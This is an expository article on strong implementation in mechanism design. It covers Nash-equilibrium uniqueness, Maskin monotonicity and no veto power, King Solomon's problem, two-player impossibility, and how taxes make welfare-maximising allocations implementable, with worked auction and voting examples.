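# Strong implementation in mechanism design: making every equilibrium yield the desired outcome, and using taxes to enforce hard constraints

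## What does it mean for every equilibrium to give the desired outcome?

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that looks for rules under which self-interested people will reach a given goal. A town wants to build a bridge only if the residents value it above its cost. A government wants a radio licence to go to the firm that can make the most of it, and a network operator wants to share a link's capacity without ever exceeding it. In each case the designer does not know what the possible results are worth to the participants, who may gain by hiding this information. The field dates from 1960, when the economist Leonid Hurwicz described a mechanism as a system of communication in which people send messages and a rule set in advance turns them into an outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey for the prize that Hurwicz shared with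 Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, likens a mechanism to a machine that processes private information, whether true or false.

The same rules often permit several equilibria, or stable patterns of behaviour, and the designer may have intended only one of them. Weak implementation requires at least one equilibrium to give the desired outcome, and strong implementation also requires that no equilibrium give a different one. A tax can make an undesired pattern unstable, and it can also deter people from breaking a limit such as the capacity of the link.

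### Players, messages and taxes

The problem has n players and a set A of possible outcomes. A state, θ, is a complete description of the players' preferences over A. The designer's goal is a social choice rule F, which gives the set F(θ) of outcomes the designer wants in each state θ. If F(θ) always contains exactly one outcome, economists call the rule a social choice function and write f(θ).

The designer cannot observe θ, so the rules can depend only on the messages players send. A mechanism consists of a message space Mᵢ for each player i, which is the set of messages i may send, and an outcome function g, which assigns an outcome g(m) to every profile of messages m = (m₁, …, mₙ). For example, the messages are numbers in a sealed-bid auction and names on a ballot. The mechanism and the players' preferences together define a game, called the induced game, which is different in each state.

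A Nash equilibrium of the induced game is a profile of messages from which no single player gains by changing only their own message. If uᵢ(a, θ) is player i's utility from outcome a in state θ, then m is an equilibrium when, for every player i and every alternative message m′ᵢ,

uᵢ(g(m), θ) ≥ uᵢ(g(m′ᵢ, m₋ᵢ), θ),

where m₋ᵢ stands for the messages of everyone except i. The usual justification for this concept assumes that the players know the state, even though the designer does not. Where players know only their own preferences, theorists use Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's message is best on average, given what that player believes about the others.

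With money available, an outcome has two parts, an allocation x (who gets the licence, how much capacity each user has) and a tax tᵢ for each player, which may be negative. Utility is quasi-linear when it equals the value of the allocation minus the tax:

uᵢ = vᵢ(x, θ) − tᵢ.

A unit of tax then reduces every player's utility by the same amount, regardless of wealth. That makes total value, the sum of the vᵢ, a sensible measure of efficiency, and it lets the designer offset any finite gain with a large enough tax. Many goals concern only x and leave the designer free to choose the taxes.

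E(θ) denotes the set of outcomes that the mechanism produces in the Nash equilibria of state θ. The mechanism weakly implements F if, in every state, at least one member of E(θ) belongs to F(θ). It strongly implements F if, in every state, E(θ) is not empty and all its members belong to F(θ).

The words "not empty" matter. Suppose two players each call heads or tails, and the first wins a coin from the second if the calls match and loses one if they differ. Whoever has just lost would rather have called the other side, so no pair of calls is an equilibrium. It is then true that every equilibrium of this game is efficient, and equally true that every equilibrium is wasteful, because there are none. A mechanism of this kind gives the designer no prediction at all. (Randomised calls would give the game an equilibrium. Much of the literature sets randomisation aside at first and treats it separately.)

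### An auction with a right and a wrong winner

The second-price auction passes the weak test but fails the strong one. Two bidders submit sealed bids for one object. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, and the loser pays nothing. Ann values the object at 10 and Bob values it at 6. The goal is to give the object to whoever values it more, whatever the price.

If both bid their values, Ann wins and pays 6. Her utility is 10 − 6 = 4 and Bob's is 0. Suppose instead that Ann bids 0 and Bob bids 20. Bob wins and pays 0, so his utility is 6 and Ann's is 0. Both pairs of bids are equilibria, as a check of the possible deviations confirms:

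| Bids | Deviation | Result | Deviator's utility | Utility before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 10, Bob 6 | Ann bids another amount above 6 | Ann wins, pays 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Ann 10, Bob 6 | Ann bids below 6 | Ann loses | 0 | 4 |
| Ann 10, Bob 6 | Bob bids another amount below 10 | Bob loses | 0 | 0 |
| Ann 10, Bob 6 | Bob bids above 10 | Bob wins, pays 10 | −4 | 0 |
| Ann 0, Bob 20 | Ann bids another amount below 20 | Ann loses | 0 | 0 |
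| Ann 0, Bob 20 | Ann bids above 20 | Ann wins, pays 20 | −10 | 0 |
| Ann 0, Bob 20 | Bob bids another amount above 0 | Bob wins, pays 0 | 6 | 6 |

Deviating to an exact tie never helps, because the deviator gets either the winner's or the loser's result at that price, or a lottery between them. In the second case, Bob's one remaining option, a bid of 0, is such a tie.

In the bad equilibrium the object creates a value of 6 instead of the possible 10, and the seller collects nothing. The same happens with bids other than 0 and 20, because any pair in which Ann bids at most 6 and Bob bids at least 10 is an equilibrium with the wrong winner. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, plot all the equilibria for two bidders, which form a large good region and a large bad one. The problem remains with more bidders. For any number of bidders with values between 0 and 1, *Learning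 in repeated auctions* (2020) gives the equilibrium in which one bidder always bids 1 and everyone else bids 0.

This is surprising because honest bidding in a second-price auction is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other bid whatever the rival does. Theorists call a rule strategy-proof if honest reporting is dominant for every player. But dominance concerns one player at a time, and it permits ties. When Bob bids 20, Ann gets 0 whether she bids 0 or her true 10. When Ann bids 0, Bob gets 6 whether he bids 20 or his true 6. Each is indifferent between the false bid and the honest one, but the two false bids together make Bob the winner instead of Ann. Saijo and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition they call the rectangular property. If every player is indifferent between a false report and the truth, given the others' false reports, then the false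 reports together must lead to the same outcome as the true ones. They prove that a social choice function has a mechanism with both honest dominant strategies and no bad Nash equilibrium exactly when the function is strategy-proof and has the rectangular property. Efficient rules for divisible goods can meet both conditions, but no rule that maximises total value in a yes-or-no public decision can. Cason, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato write in *Secure Implementation Experiments* that almost all strategy-proof mechanisms have a continuum of Nash equilibria.

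### The revelation principle and what it leaves out

Most work in mechanism design does not need to consider every possible mechanism, because of a result called the revelation principle. Allan Gibbard stated the first version in 1973, and several economists, most notably Myerson, extended it over the following decade. A player's type is the player's private information, and a direct mechanism is one in which players only report their types. The principle is that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium and gives the same outcome.

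The proof starts with an equilibrium of any mechanism, in which a player of type t sends the message m(t). Now suppose that in a new mechanism each player reports a type, and reporting t′ has the same effect as sending m(t′) in the old one. In the old equilibrium, a player of type t liked sending m(t) at least as well as sending m(t′), so when everyone else reports honestly in the new mechanism, that player likes reporting t at least as well as reporting t′. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and it gives the same outcome as the old equilibrium.

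The argument follows only one equilibrium from the old mechanism to the new one. The new mechanism may have equilibria that the old one lacked, because the direct mechanism keeps only the messages that some type sends in the chosen equilibrium. Each discarded message was a possible deviation, and a profile of messages is an equilibrium when no agent can gain by deviating. A profile that was not an equilibrium in the old mechanism can therefore become one when the deviations that ruled it out are removed.

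Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example that isolates the effect. Each of two players is of type 0 or type 1 with equal probability, each reports a type, and the outcome is the pair of reports. Each player gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. It is an equilibrium for both to tell the truth, and also for both to lie. We can add a third message, C, with consequences that make C better than lying whatever the other player does, and make truth better than C once lying is ruled out. The last row and last column below show one choice of payoffs that works.

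| Own message | Other is truthful | Other lies | Other sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −½ | ½ | 0 |

The second and third rows show that C beats lying in every column, so nobody lies. Once lying is ruled out for both players, truth beats C in both remaining columns. Honesty is now the only equilibrium, and in it nobody sends C. Applying the revelation principle would therefore remove C because nobody uses it, which would bring back the equilibrium in which everyone lies. No direct mechanism avoids this problem. Each player has two types and only two possible reports. To match the outcome to the types in every case, each type must send a different report, which leaves no report to trigger the consequences of C.

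Whitmeyer concludes from such cases that a designer can restrict attention to direct mechanisms in every environment only by judging each mechanism by its best equilibrium. This makes the revelation principle a "principle of optimism".

A version of the revelation principle still holds for strong implementation. In *Complexity of Strong Implementability*, Thielen and Krumke (2009) adapt a result of Dilip Mookherjee and Stefan Reichelstein to mechanisms with payments. If some mechanism strongly implements a social choice function, then so does one in which each player either reports a type or sends one of a set of extra messages, and in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. The construction takes one equilibrium of the original mechanism, renames its messages after the types that send them, and keeps all the unused messages as the extra ones. Taxes can sometimes replace the extra messages.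 Whitmeyer shows that the designer can come as close as she likes to the expected payoff of any equilibrium of any mechanism, using a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is honest. The result assumes that types are statistically independent, each player's values depend only on that player's own type, utility is quasi-linear and taxes can be arbitrarily large.

### Full, strong and weak

Terminology varies across the literature. Thielen and Krumke use "strong implementation" for the requirement that an equilibrium exist and that every equilibrium give the desired outcome. Most economists call this full implementation. *Market tallies* (2026), for instance, uses "weakly implements" and "fully implements" for weak and strong implementation as defined above.

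The handbook chapter *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) uses different terms. It calls implementation full when the set of equilibrium outcomes equals the desired set, E(θ) = F(θ), so that every desired outcome also occurs in some equilibrium. It calls implementation weak when E(θ) is only required to be non-empty and lie inside F(θ), which is strong implementation as defined above. Suppose Ann and Bob both value the object at 10, so that either would be a proper winner. A mechanism whose only equilibrium gives it to Ann satisfies the chapter's definition of weak implementation but not of full implementation. The difference matters little in practice. It disappears when only one outcome is desired in each state, and, as Maskin and Sjostrom point out, weakly implementing a rule amounts to fully implementing a narrower rule that drops the desired outcomes that never occur.

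"Strong" has a different meaning in "strong Nash equilibrium", which is a strategy profile from which no group of players can deviate together in a way that benefits all its members. *Implementation and strong Nash equilibrium* (Maskin, 1978) studies mechanisms for players who can form such coalitions, and *A Simple Sufficient Condition for Strong Implementation* (Korpela, 2013) calls this problem "strong implementation". A strong Nash equilibrium can still give a bad outcome. In the auction, the bids of 0 and 20 form a strong Nash equilibrium if the bidders cannot pay each other on the side, because Bob already gets the object for nothing and no joint change of bids can make him better off.

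### Is one good equilibrium enough?

Much of applied mechanism design aims only for weak implementation. If honesty is an equilibrium, it is an obvious one for players to settle on, because the designer can recommend it and it takes no clever planning. If honesty is also dominant, a player need not guess what the others will do, whereas Ann's bid of 0 makes sense only if she is confident that Bob will bid high. Maskin and Sjostrom note that researchers studying dominant strategies typically worry much less about multiple equilibria for this reason. Weak implementation is also far easier to analyse. For finite problems, a computer can decide whether a goal is weakly implementable in time polynomial in the number of type profiles. For strong implementation, Thielen and Krumke could prove only that a polynomial amount of memory suffices, and they conjecture that the problem is among the hardest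 that can be solved with polynomial memory.

Weak implementation can be a nearly empty requirement. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a mechanism for three or more players who all know the state. Everyone reports the state, and the designer applies the social choice function f to the consensus, ignoring a single dissenter. If everyone reports truthfully, no one can change the outcome alone, so truth is an equilibrium. This works for every social choice function, even one whose outcomes everyone dislikes. But a unanimous report of any false state is an equilibrium for the same reason. The designer can only hope that people will choose the true report, since their incentives do not favour it over any other unanimous report.

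That hope is weakest when the players do better in a different equilibrium, and they often do. *Stopping agents from "cheating"* (Ma, Moore and Turnbull, 1988) examines a case that Joel Demski and David Sappington found in 1984, in which the best contract for an employer with two agents has a second equilibrium that both agents prefer. A bad equilibrium need not benefit anyone. The Nobel committee's *Popular information* on the 2007 prize gives double auctions as an example of mechanisms with many equilibria, some with very little trade. In these auctions, buyers and sellers both post prices.

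In *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, Brown, Park and Velez (2026) ran a laboratory experiment with 159 subjects. An employer wants to pay experts more than beginners but must rely on what two workers report about themselves. The payoffs come from a 1985 example by Rafael Repullo, in which a beginner's report doesn't affect that beginner's own earnings. But two beginners earn 2 each if both are honest and 4 each if both claim to be experts. When the messages had neutral labels ("Option A", "Option B"), beginners chose the truthful one only 20% of the time. When they had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", they were honest 65% of the time.

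The second figure is the fairer test of the claim that people will gravitate to the truth, because under neutral labels nothing draws them to the truthful choice. It partly supports that claim, though a third of the beginners' reports were still false. The experiment also bears on the argument that people will avoid dominated strategies, such as Ann's bid of 0. In another treatment, the experimenters added a third option that made the beginner's lie weakly dominated, meaning it was never better than the truth and was worse if the other worker took the third option. With neutral labels, honest choices rose only to about 27%. Hardly anyone took the third option, so the lie cost an expected five to nine cents, far less than the workers gained by lying together.

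Designing richer messages doesn't solve the employer's problem either. In a version of Repullo's theorem, Brown and colleagues prove that if a mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the employer's preferred outcomes and holds whatever the workers believe about each other, it also has such an equilibrium that gives the workers' preferred outcomes. The obstacle is the employer's goal, which violates Maskin monotonicity, a condition that any goal must meet to be strongly implementable in Nash equilibrium. The employer wants high pay and shared work for two experts but something else for two beginners, even though the beginners rank high pay and shared work just as high as the experts do.

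## Which goals can be strongly implemented in Nash equilibrium?

Maskin identified monotonicity, the condition that the employer's goal violates, in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, which circulated from 1977 and appeared in a journal in 1999. Maskin (1999) showed that monotonicity and a second, milder condition are together enough for strong implementation when there are at least three players.

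Let Lᵢ(a, θ) be the set of outcomes that player i ranks no higher than a in state θ. Outcome a does not fall in i's ranking between θ and θ′ if Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′), so that i still likes a at least as well as everything that a matched or beat before. A social choice rule F is Maskin monotonic if, for all states θ and θ′ and every outcome a in F(θ),

if Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every player i, then a ∈ F(θ′).

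Equivalently, if the designer wants a in state θ but not in θ′, some player i must like some outcome b no better than a in θ but strictly better than a in θ′. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) calls i the "whistle-blower" and b the "test allocation". Suppose everyone claims that the state is θ when it is really θ′. The designer can safely let i object by asking for b, because i would gain nothing by doing so if the claim were true.

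Monotonicity is necessary because an equilibrium remains an equilibrium after any change of preferences that doesn't lower its outcome in any player's ranking. Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium m in state θ, with outcome a. Player i can reach a certain set of outcomes by changing only their own message. Since m is an equilibrium, i likes none of them better than a, so they all lie in Lᵢ(a, θ). Now let the state change to θ′, with a falling in nobody's ranking. Each player can reach the same outcomes as before, and these all lie in Lᵢ(a, θ′) too, so nobody gains by deviating. Therefore m is still an equilibrium in θ′, and a strongly implemented goal must allow a there as well.

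Strictly speaking, this proves that the equilibrium outcomes of any mechanism form a monotonic rule. If F names one outcome in each state, strong implementation makes F and the equilibrium outcomes coincide, so F must be monotonic. If F allows several outcomes, it need not be monotonic itself, but it must contain a monotonic rule with at least one outcome in every state. Maskin and Sjostrom show how to find the largest monotonic rule contained in F. This rule keeps outcome a in state θ only if F also includes a in every state where a has not fallen in anyone's ranking relative to θ. If some state is left with no outcome, no mechanism strongly implements F.

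A monotonic rule also cannot depend on how strongly people feel. If everyone ranks the outcomes the same way in two states, no outcome falls in anyone's ranking between them, so the rule must include the same outcomes in both. A goal such as maximising the sum of utilities is therefore not monotonic if utilities can change while rankings stay fixed. Money can remove this difficulty, because a person's ranking of outcomes combined with taxes depends on how much they would pay for each outcome.

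### King Solomon's problem

In the biblical story, two women each claim to be the mother of a child. Solomon threatens to cut the child in half, then awards it to the woman who gives up her claim to save its life. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, presents a version with four outcomes, taken from Glazer and Ma. Both women, here called Anna and Bess, know who the mother is, but Solomon does not. The mother would rather lose the child than see it cut, while the impostor has the opposite preference.

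| Rank | Anna, if Anna is the mother | Bess, if Anna is the mother | Anna, if Bess is the mother | Bess, if Bess is the mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Child to Anna | Child to Bess | Child to Anna | Child to Bess |
| 2 | Child to Bess | Child cut | Child cut | Child to Anna |
| 3 | Child cut | Child to Anna | Child to Bess | Child cut |
| 4 | All punished | All punished | All punished | All punished |

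Solomon wants to give the child to its mother, who is Anna in one state and Bess in the other. Anna ranks the outcome "child to Anna" first in both states. Bess ranks it above only "all punished" when Anna is the mother, but above both "all punished" and "child cut" when Bess is the mother. Solomon accepts this outcome in the first state, and it falls in neither woman's ranking in the second, so monotonicity requires him to accept it there too. His goal is not monotonic, because in the second state he wants to give the child to Bess.

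The same conclusion follows from looking at what Bess can do. Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium that gives Anna the child when Anna is the mother. In that equilibrium, no message available to Bess can lead to "child to Bess" or "child cut", because as the impostor she would prefer either and would deviate. If Bess is the mother, she would deviate only to get "child to Bess", which none of her messages can produce. Anna has her favourite outcome, so she will not deviate either. The same messages are therefore also an equilibrium when Bess is the mother, and Anna still gets the child.

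The women's rankings differ between the states, but neither woman moves "child to Anna" down. Anna swaps "child to Bess" and "child cut" and keeps "child to Anna" on top, while Bess moves "child to Anna" up.

Solomon gave the child to its mother by breaking his own rules. In Serrano's account, he asked both women who the mother was, and promised to give the child to the woman they agreed on and to cut it if they disagreed. Suppose Anna is the mother and both women believe him. If both name Anna, Bess prefers to disagree and have the child cut. If each names herself, Anna prefers to name Bess, and if each names the other, Anna prefers to name herself. The only equilibrium is for both to name Bess, which gives the child to the impostor. When the real mother gave up her claim, Solomon gave her the child anyway. Artemov (2006), in *Imminent Nash Implementation as a Solution to King Solomon's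 Dilemma*, points out that this relied on the women not foreseeing the change of rules. If they had, each would have named the other. Several economists have since used money to solve versions of the problem.

*Mechanism Design* (Maskin 2007) gives an example with the useful kind of preference reversal. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob, and wants one that both rank first or second. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety. In state 1 they think mostly of the present, and in state 2 mostly of the future.

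| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gas | Nuclear | Nuclear | Oil |
| 2 | Oil | Oil | Gas | Gas |
| 3 | Coal | Coal | Coal | Coal |
| 4 | Nuclear | Gas | Oil | Nuclear |

The authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Asking the consumers to name the state and tossing a coin if they disagree would not work. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she would always say "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he would always say "state 1". But the goal is monotonic, because oil falls in Alice's ranking from state 1 to state 2, and gas falls in Bob's from state 2 to state 1. A mechanism with two messages for each consumer implements it, with Alice choosing the row and Bob choosing the column.

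| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Oil | Coal |
| Bottom | Nuclear | Gas |

In state 1, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, and Alice's best reply is Top, so the only equilibrium gives oil. In state 2, Bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply is Right, so the only equilibrium gives gas. Nuclear power is the test allocation for both of them. If the messages lead to oil in state 2, Alice can switch to Bottom and get nuclear power, which is her favourite in state 2 and her last choice in state 1. If they lead to gas in state 1, Bob can switch to Left and get nuclear power, which is his favourite in state 1 and his last choice in state 2.

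### A mechanism for every monotonic goal

The energy mechanism suits one problem, but Maskin's sufficiency theorem is general. It states that with three or more players, any rule that satisfies monotonicity and no veto power is strongly implementable in Nash equilibrium, and that every outcome in F(θ) then occurs in some equilibrium. No veto power means that if all players, or all but one, rank an outcome top in some state, F must include it in that state, so the remaining player cannot veto it. Maskin's 1977 proof was incomplete. Steven Williams, Repullo and Tatsuyoshi Saijo published rigorous versions between 1986 and 1988, all of which build a mechanism explicitly.

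In Repullo's version, which Serrano presents, each player reports a state, an outcome and a non-negative integer. Three rules turn the reports into an outcome.

1. Agreement: if everyone reports the same state θ, the same outcome a from F(θ) and the integer 0, the outcome is a.
2. A single dissenter: if everyone except player j agrees in this way and j sends something else, then j gets the outcome j names, provided it is in Lⱼ(a, θ). If it is not, the outcome is a.
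3. Everything else: the player who reports the highest integer gets the outcome they name, and a fixed order of the players settles ties.

Under the second rule, whether the dissenter j's request is granted depends on the state that the others report. If they report θ, j can have any outcome that j would like no better than a in θ. This lets j expose a false report without being able to gain by contradicting a true one.

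The first step of the proof is to find an equilibrium for each desired outcome. Let θ be the true state and a any outcome in F(θ), and suppose everyone reports θ, a and 0. A player who deviates alone triggers the second rule, and can get only outcomes they like no better than a. Nobody gains by deviating, so these reports are an equilibrium with outcome a.

It remains to show that no equilibrium has an undesired outcome. Suppose first that everyone agrees on a and on a state θ that may be false. If F does not include a in the true state, then by monotonicity there is a whistle-blower, a player i who likes some outcome b no better than a in θ but strictly better in the true state. Player i can ask for b, and the second rule grants it, so the agreement is not an equilibrium. The proof uses monotonicity only in this step.

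Now suppose an equilibrium has a single dissenter j. Any other player can trigger the third rule by sending a different message, and can then win with a high enough integer and choose any outcome. Since none of them wants to do so, everyone except j must already rank the current outcome top, so F includes it by no veto power. In an equilibrium under the third rule, every player could win by naming a higher integer, so everyone must already have their favourite outcome, and F again includes it by no veto power.

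The second rule relies on the assumption of three players. When two or more players agree and one does not, the dissenter is easy to identify, but when there are only two players and they contradict each other, either could be the dissenter. The contest to name the highest integer prevents disagreement that leads to a bad outcome from being stable, although many economists find such a contest unnatural. The proof also leaves out randomised messages.

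### Goals that allow a veto

No veto power always holds when outcomes divide goods among three or more people who each want more for themselves. As Maskin explains, no two of them can both have the largest possible share, so no outcome can be the favorite of all but one. The condition is more restrictive in elections. The Borda count, for example, which gives candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking, can violate it. Suppose three voters rank four candidates, with 4 points for first place, 3 for second, and so on. Two voters rank b first and a second, and the third ranks a first and b last. Candidate a wins by 10 points to 9, although two of the three voters rank b first.

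Some sensible goals deliberately give every player a veto. One is to accept any outcome that every player likes at least as well as a fixed status quo. This goal is monotonic, because an outcome that doesn't fall in anyone's ranking cannot drop below the status quo. It fails the no-veto-power condition, because a single player who prefers the status quo can block everyone else's favourite. The mechanism above still implements it. A dissenter can always ask for the status quo, so no equilibrium can leave the dissenter with anything worse. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) gives another example, a betting market where winners share the pool. The market's equilibrium prices also fail the no-veto-power condition but are still implementable.

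No veto power is therefore not necessary. Monotonicity is necessary, but not sufficient on its own. In 1990, John Moore and Repullo found a condition that is both, which they called μ. Maskin and Sjostrom explain it by showing how the mechanism can fail when a goal allows vetoes. Suppose the others report θ and a, and the second rule lets player j have some outcome c. In another state, c may be the best outcome j can get and everyone else's favourite, even though F does not include it. In that state, the others' false report and j's request for c form a bad equilibrium. Maskin and Sjostrom call such a c "awkward", and the designer has to remove it from the outcomes available to j.

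They illustrate this with three voters and the outcomes a, b and c. The goal is to choose between a and b by majority, and to accept c as well only if all three voters rank it first. Suppose that in state θ, voter j has the ranking b, a, c, and the other two prefer a to b. The desired outcome is a, and the second rule would let j switch from a to c. Now consider a state in which j has the ranking b, c, a, and the other two rank c first. If the others report θ and a, j will ask for c and nobody will want to deviate, but c is not acceptable because j does not rank it first. The solution is to give j no alternative to a in this case. The goal remains implementable because the remaining reversals are enough to break every false agreement.

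Removing outcomes from these lists also removes possible objections, so the goal must satisfy a stricter form of monotonicity: a must stay in F whenever each player still ranks it at least as high as every outcome left on their list, even if they now rank it below one that the designer removed. Maskin and Sjostrom show that with three or more players, this condition is both necessary and sufficient if every strict ranking of the outcomes is possible. Vladimir Danilov reached an equivalent condition in 1992, starting from the outcomes to keep. An outcome c stays on i's list at a and θ if, in some state, F includes c and Lᵢ(a, θ) contains every outcome that i ranks no higher than c. If some rankings are impossible, the exact test takes more work, because removing one set of awkward outcomes can make others awkward, and the designer may have to repeat the process several times.

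### Why two players are harder

With only two players, the designer must punish a deviation without knowing who deviated. Suppose the messages (m₁, m₂) are an equilibrium with outcome a in state θ, and (m₁′, m₂′) are an equilibrium with outcome a′ in state θ′. Now the designer receives m₁ from player 1 and m₂′ from player 2. If the state is θ, player 2 has deviated, and if it is θ′, player 1 has. The result must be some outcome b that player 2 likes no better than a in θ and player 1 likes no better than a′ in θ′. If there is no such b, no mechanism can implement the goal.

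In the energy example, coal and nuclear power serve this purpose. If Alice plays Top and Bob plays Right, then either Bob has deviated in state 1 and gets coal instead of oil, or Alice has deviated in state 2 and gets coal instead of gas. In either case, the deviator is worse off. In an economy, leaving both players with nothing usually works. "All punished" works in Solomon's problem, so he doesn't fail because there are only two women. Adding a third person, such as a witness, would help only if that person ranked "child to Anna" lower when Bess is the mother than when Anna is.

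Moore and Repullo, and separately Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen in 1991, found the exact conditions for two players. These are much more restrictive than the conditions for three or more players if each player could have any strict ranking of the outcomes. Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler, and also Maskin, proved that in this case any mechanism that never leads to an outcome both players would agree to replace must have a dictator, a player who always gets their favourite outcome.

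The proof first shows that, for every outcome a, one of the two players must be able to reach a whatever the other does. Otherwise there would be a pair of messages from which neither player could reach a by changing their own message. Call the outcome of those messages x. If both players ranked a first and x second, the pair would be an equilibrium, although both would prefer a to x. The player who can always reach a must also be the one who can always reach any other outcome b. If they were different players, there would be no equilibrium when the first ranked a top and the second ranked b top, because a player who wasn't getting their favourite could always switch messages to get it. One player can therefore get any outcome, whatever the other does.

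With three or more players, some efficient rules without a dictator can be implemented in Nash equilibrium. One is the king-maker rule, in which one player names another, who then picks the outcome. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) prove in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* that this result depends on players being self-interested. If each player's opponents instead act together to do the best they can for that player, every implementable efficient rule is again dictatorial, for any number of players.

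### Which familiar rules pass?

The king-maker rule accepts more than one outcome in some states. Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1977 that requiring a goal to select exactly one outcome in each state leads to dictatorship again, even with many players. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, every strict ranking of them is possible, and the goal f selects at least three different outcomes across the states. If f is monotonic, then it is dictatorial, meaning that it always selects the same player's favourite among the outcomes it ever selects.

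Serrano gives a proof that uses little more than monotonicity. First, f must respect unanimity. If f selects a in some state, it still selects a after a moves to the top of every ranking, and so it selects a in every state in which everyone ranks a first. Now take a state in which everyone ranks a first and b last. Raise b to the top of player 1's ranking, then player 2's, and so on. By monotonicity, the selection can change only when b passes a in someone's ranking, and then only to b. By the end everyone ranks b first, so f selects b, and the selection must have changed from a to b when b passed a in some player j's ranking.

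Next, move a down in the other players' rankings, to the bottom for those before j and to just above b, which is last, for those after j. Each player still ranks b above the same outcomes as before, so f still selects b if j prefers b to a, and still selects a if j ranks a first and b second. In the second case, place a third outcome, c, just above a and b in the others' rankings and between a and b in j's. Since a has fallen in nobody's ranking, f still selects a. Then let the players after j swap a and b, so that everyone except j ranks a last. The selection must be a or b. If it were b, f would still select b after c moved to the top of every ranking, because everyone already prefers c to b. That would contradict unanimity, so f selects a, although only j likes it. In any other state in which j ranks a first, a has fallen in nobody's ranking, so f selects it there too. The same reasoning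 gives every outcome a player who can impose it, and this must always be the same player, because two players with different favourites could not both impose them.

Most voting rules are not dictatorial, so they have to fail monotonicity. Under plurality rule, the candidate with the most first places wins. Suppose three voters rank a first, two rank b first, and two have the ranking c, b, a, so a wins. If the last two voters change their ranking to b, c, a, then b wins by four votes to three, although a has not fallen in any voter's ranking. Any mechanism that elects a in the first state therefore has an equilibrium that elects a in the second. The Borda count and the Copeland rule, which scores candidates by their head-to-head wins, also fail monotonicity. Maskin and Sjostrom note that with three or more candidates, none of these rules contains a monotonic rule, so the designer cannot fix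 the problem by choosing how to break ties.

Rules that weigh one person's sacrifice against another's can fail for a similar reason. In *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) score a policy for each of two people by the share of all policies that the person likes no better, then choose the policy whose lower score is as high as possible. Suppose policies run from 0 to 1, and one person prefers lower numbers while the other prefers higher ones. The compromise is 0.5. If the first person's favourite becomes 0.4, and they like policies less the further they are from it, then 0.5 rises in their ranking, but the compromise moves to 0.6, where both scores are 0.6. It moves because the first person is now easier to please, which leaves room for a policy the second person prefers. Echenique and Núñez instead implement their rule by having the two people take turns.

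The dictatorship result has three main assumptions, and dropping any one of them makes it possible to implement some useful goals. With two candidates and an odd number of voters, majority rule is monotonic and satisfies no veto power. Some rules that allow several outcomes also satisfy both conditions. The weak Pareto rule, which accepts every outcome that the players would not unanimously replace with another, does so whatever the possible preferences, but it is permissive, since it accepts any player's favourite outcome. The stricter Pareto rule also rejects an outcome if a change would help someone and hurt no one, and it is not monotonic if players can be indifferent. Suppose it accepts outcome a in a state where one player prefers outcome b. If everyone else becomes indifferent between the two, outcome a need not fall in anyone's ranking, but the rule must now reject it.

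The third option is to know something about preferences in advance. In an exchange economy, the goal of reaching a competitive market allocation is monotonic if everyone ends up with some of every good. It may not be monotonic when someone ends up with none of a good, because the market outcome may then depend on how people rank bundles larger than the economy can supply. A modified rule solves this by letting people choose only among bundles that do not exceed the total supply.

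Taxes give the designer even more room. Suppose utility is quasi-linear, taxes can take any value, and the designer wants the allocation with the greatest total value but does not care who pays. Let x be that allocation in state θ, and suppose that x with its taxes falls in nobody's ranking when the state changes to θ′. For any other allocation y, there was a tax that made player i exactly indifferent between the two in θ. Player i must still like x at least as well at those taxes, which means that

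vᵢ(x, θ′) − vᵢ(y, θ′) ≥ vᵢ(x, θ) − vᵢ(y, θ).

Adding this up over the players shows that x's lead over y in total value has not shrunk. Since x was at least as good as y before, it still is, so the goal is monotonic. The no-veto-power condition holds automatically, because everyone always wants to pay less. Therefore, with three or more bidders who know each other's values, some mechanism gives the object to the bidder who values it most in every equilibrium, even though the second-price auction does not. This argument does not apply to the employer in Repullo's example, because the employer's goal includes how much each person is paid.

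## What must the messages contain, and how large must the message space be?

Repullo's mechanism can give the object to the right bidder in every equilibrium, but it needs larger messages than the second-price auction, where a bid is a single number. Each message contains a description of everyone's preferences, an outcome and an integer. If the players all agree on a false description, the description and the outcome let one of them show that it is false. The integer prevents the players from disagreeing in equilibrium.

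### Objections that the designer can check

Suppose three bidders know each other's values for an object, which are 10 for Ann, 6 for Bob and 0 for Carol. The designer asks each bidder to report all three values and ignores a single dissenter. The bidder with the highest agreed value gets the object and pays the second-highest agreed value. If everyone reports Ann's value as 4 and the other two values truthfully, Bob wins and pays 4. These false reports are an equilibrium because no bidder can change the outcome alone.

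Now the designer adds a message that lets a lone dissenter offer to buy the object at any price. The designer accepts if, according to the other two reports, the dissenter would gain nothing compared with the agreed outcome. Suppose Ann offers 5. The others report that she values the object at 4, so by their reports she would lose 1, and the designer accepts. She really values it at 10 and gains 5, so the false consensus is not an equilibrium. If everyone reports the true values, Ann wins and pays 6. The designer then rejects any offer below 6 from Ann or Bob, so neither gains by dissenting.

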